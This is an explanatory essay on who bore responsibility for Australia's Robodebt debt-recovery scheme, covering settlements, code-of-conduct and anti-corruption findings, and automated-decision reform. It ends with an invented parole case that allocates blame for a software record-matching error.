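The scheme left an unusually good paper trail. In late 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned that averaging might not fit the law. On 20 February 2015 the minister, Scott Morrison, signed a document recording the department's advice that the scheme would need new legislation. By 3 March the draft proposal for Cabinet stated that no new legislation was needed. The draft didn't mention averaging, and it falsely stated that the method of assessing income wouldn't change. Comparing the two documents was enough to show that something had gone wrong in those 11 days.

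A class action over Australia's Robodebt scheme settled for about A$112 million in 2021. A royal commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, then released thousands of documents, including many that the claimants' lawyers hadn't seen. With these, the claimants could allege misfeasance in public office, which requires an official to have known that the conduct was unlawful and likely to cause harm, or to have been recklessly indifferent to both. The government agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million more, including A$475 million in compensation.

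Beach approved the new settlement in June 2026. He thought holding the Commonwealth liable for its officials' acts would have been "smooth sailing", but proving what each official knew would have been harder. Because the case settled, no court found any official liable for misfeasance.

#### Who faced consequences

The public bore most of the cost. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the government's total bill at more than A$2.4 billion. The budget package that introduced Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years. About 125,000 people registered for the new compensation, which averages roughly A$3,500 each after the litigation funder takes its A$35 million.

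The Australian Public Service Commission (APSC) investigated 16 people over the Robodebt scheme and found that 12 had breached the code of conduct a total of 97 times, according to the APSC's *Executive summary*. Four current employees received penalties ranging from reprimands to demotion, but the law gave the APSC no power to punish people who had left the public service, as its *Inquiry outcomes* explains. Kathryn Campbell, a former head of the Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, breached the code 12 times and received no sanction from this process. In 2024, Parliament changed the law to make clear that the commissioner could investigate former department heads, according to the APSC's *Statement by the Australian Public Service Commissioner on the Robodebt Centralised Code*.

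The royal commission also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). In March 2026 the NACC found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct (NACC 2026). Mark Withnell had intentionally misled Social Services officials during the preparation of the Cabinet proposal, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the ombudsman in 2017. According to its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, the NACC referred neither to prosecutors because it lacked enough admissible evidence and criminal courts couldn't hear key admissions made during the investigation.

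People may speak more openly to an inquiry if prosecutors can't use their answers, but that protection can make it harder to prepare a trial. A government that wants both an explanation and the option to prosecute should let police secure the documents and other independent evidence early.

The forums also disagreed about Morrison. The royal commission found that he had allowed Cabinet to be misled by failing to ask an obvious question. The NACC found that he had not been corrupt, and Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026) reports that the NACC attributed his failure to spot the misleading advice to shortcomings in the departments. Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, said the NACC had cleared him of misleading Cabinet. Being cleared of corruption doesn't by itself show that a minister asked enough questions,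 although the NACC's account of the departments supports part of his defence.

In 2017 the government took A$11,500 from Felicity de Somerville's bank account. She called the lack of consequences "grossly disappointing but not surprising". Her complaint is fair if accountability means personal punishment, but Robodebt led to more explanation and compensation than most cases, though it took years.

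Prevention has been slower. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) urged the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear path to review and algorithms open to independent experts. Rowland, Gallagher and Plibersek, in *Statement on the NACC's Operation Myrtleford report*, said the government had accepted all the recommendations, at least in principle. In September 2026 Kate Chaney, the member of parliament behind the *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026*, complained that the framework still didn't exist. The Attorney-General is now responsible for developing one, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*.

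### Allocating one parole error

Suppose a state requires a low-risk score before a parole hearing. Owen, an invented prisoner, was first arrested at 27. The vendor's software fills in age at first arrest by matching names and birth years in court records, and it picks up another man's arrest at 17. An assessor with ten minutes per file accepts the entry. The mistake raises Owen's score from six to nine. The low-risk range ends at seven, so he gets a moderate rating and no hearing. His lawyer sends the parole board the right record, but the board files the letter, and nobody corrects the score for 14 months.

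| Who | What they controlled | What they knew or could have learned | What they should answer for | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Whether a score could block a hearing | Witnesses had warned that court records contain mistakes | Making the score binding without a way to correct it | Voters, and the courts if the law is unconstitutional |
| Corrections agency | The choice of tool, the assessors' workload and what prisoners could see | The vendor's manual said that 2 per cent of matches were wrong | Not checking matches, allowing too little time and not showing Owen his answers | A legislative committee, the state auditor and the courts |
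| Vendor | The matching program and its warnings | Its own tests had produced the 2 per cent figure | Filling in doubtful matches without marking them | The agency, through a contract that should allow claims for such faults |
| Assessor | Whether to accept the entry | Owen's paper file showed the right age, but reading it took 20 minutes | Not reporting that the time limit made checking impossible | A supervisor who didn't set the time limit |
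| Parole board | Whether to ask the agency for a new score | The lawyer's letter | Ignoring the letter, but not refusing a hearing that the law forbade | A reviewing court and the governor |

If the agency scores 5,000 prisoners a year, a 2 per cent mismatch rate means about 100 wrong files a year, so neither the agency nor the vendor can call Owen's case unforeseeable. Their shares of responsibility don't have to add up to 100 per cent, because the vendor's poor design doesn't make the board's silence any more excusable.

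The state should compensate Owen without making him prove which of the five was at fault, and then recover what it can from the vendor. Otherwise he would have to investigate, probably from prison, a chain of decisions he never saw.

How responsibility is divided depends on the facts. If the software had marked the match as doubtful and the assessor had had an hour to check it, the assessor would bear much more of it. If every entry had been right and Owen was one of the many moderate-risk prisoners who would never have reoffended, nobody would have made a mistake with his file. The legislature would still have to explain why it denied a hearing to people like him when it knew there would be many.
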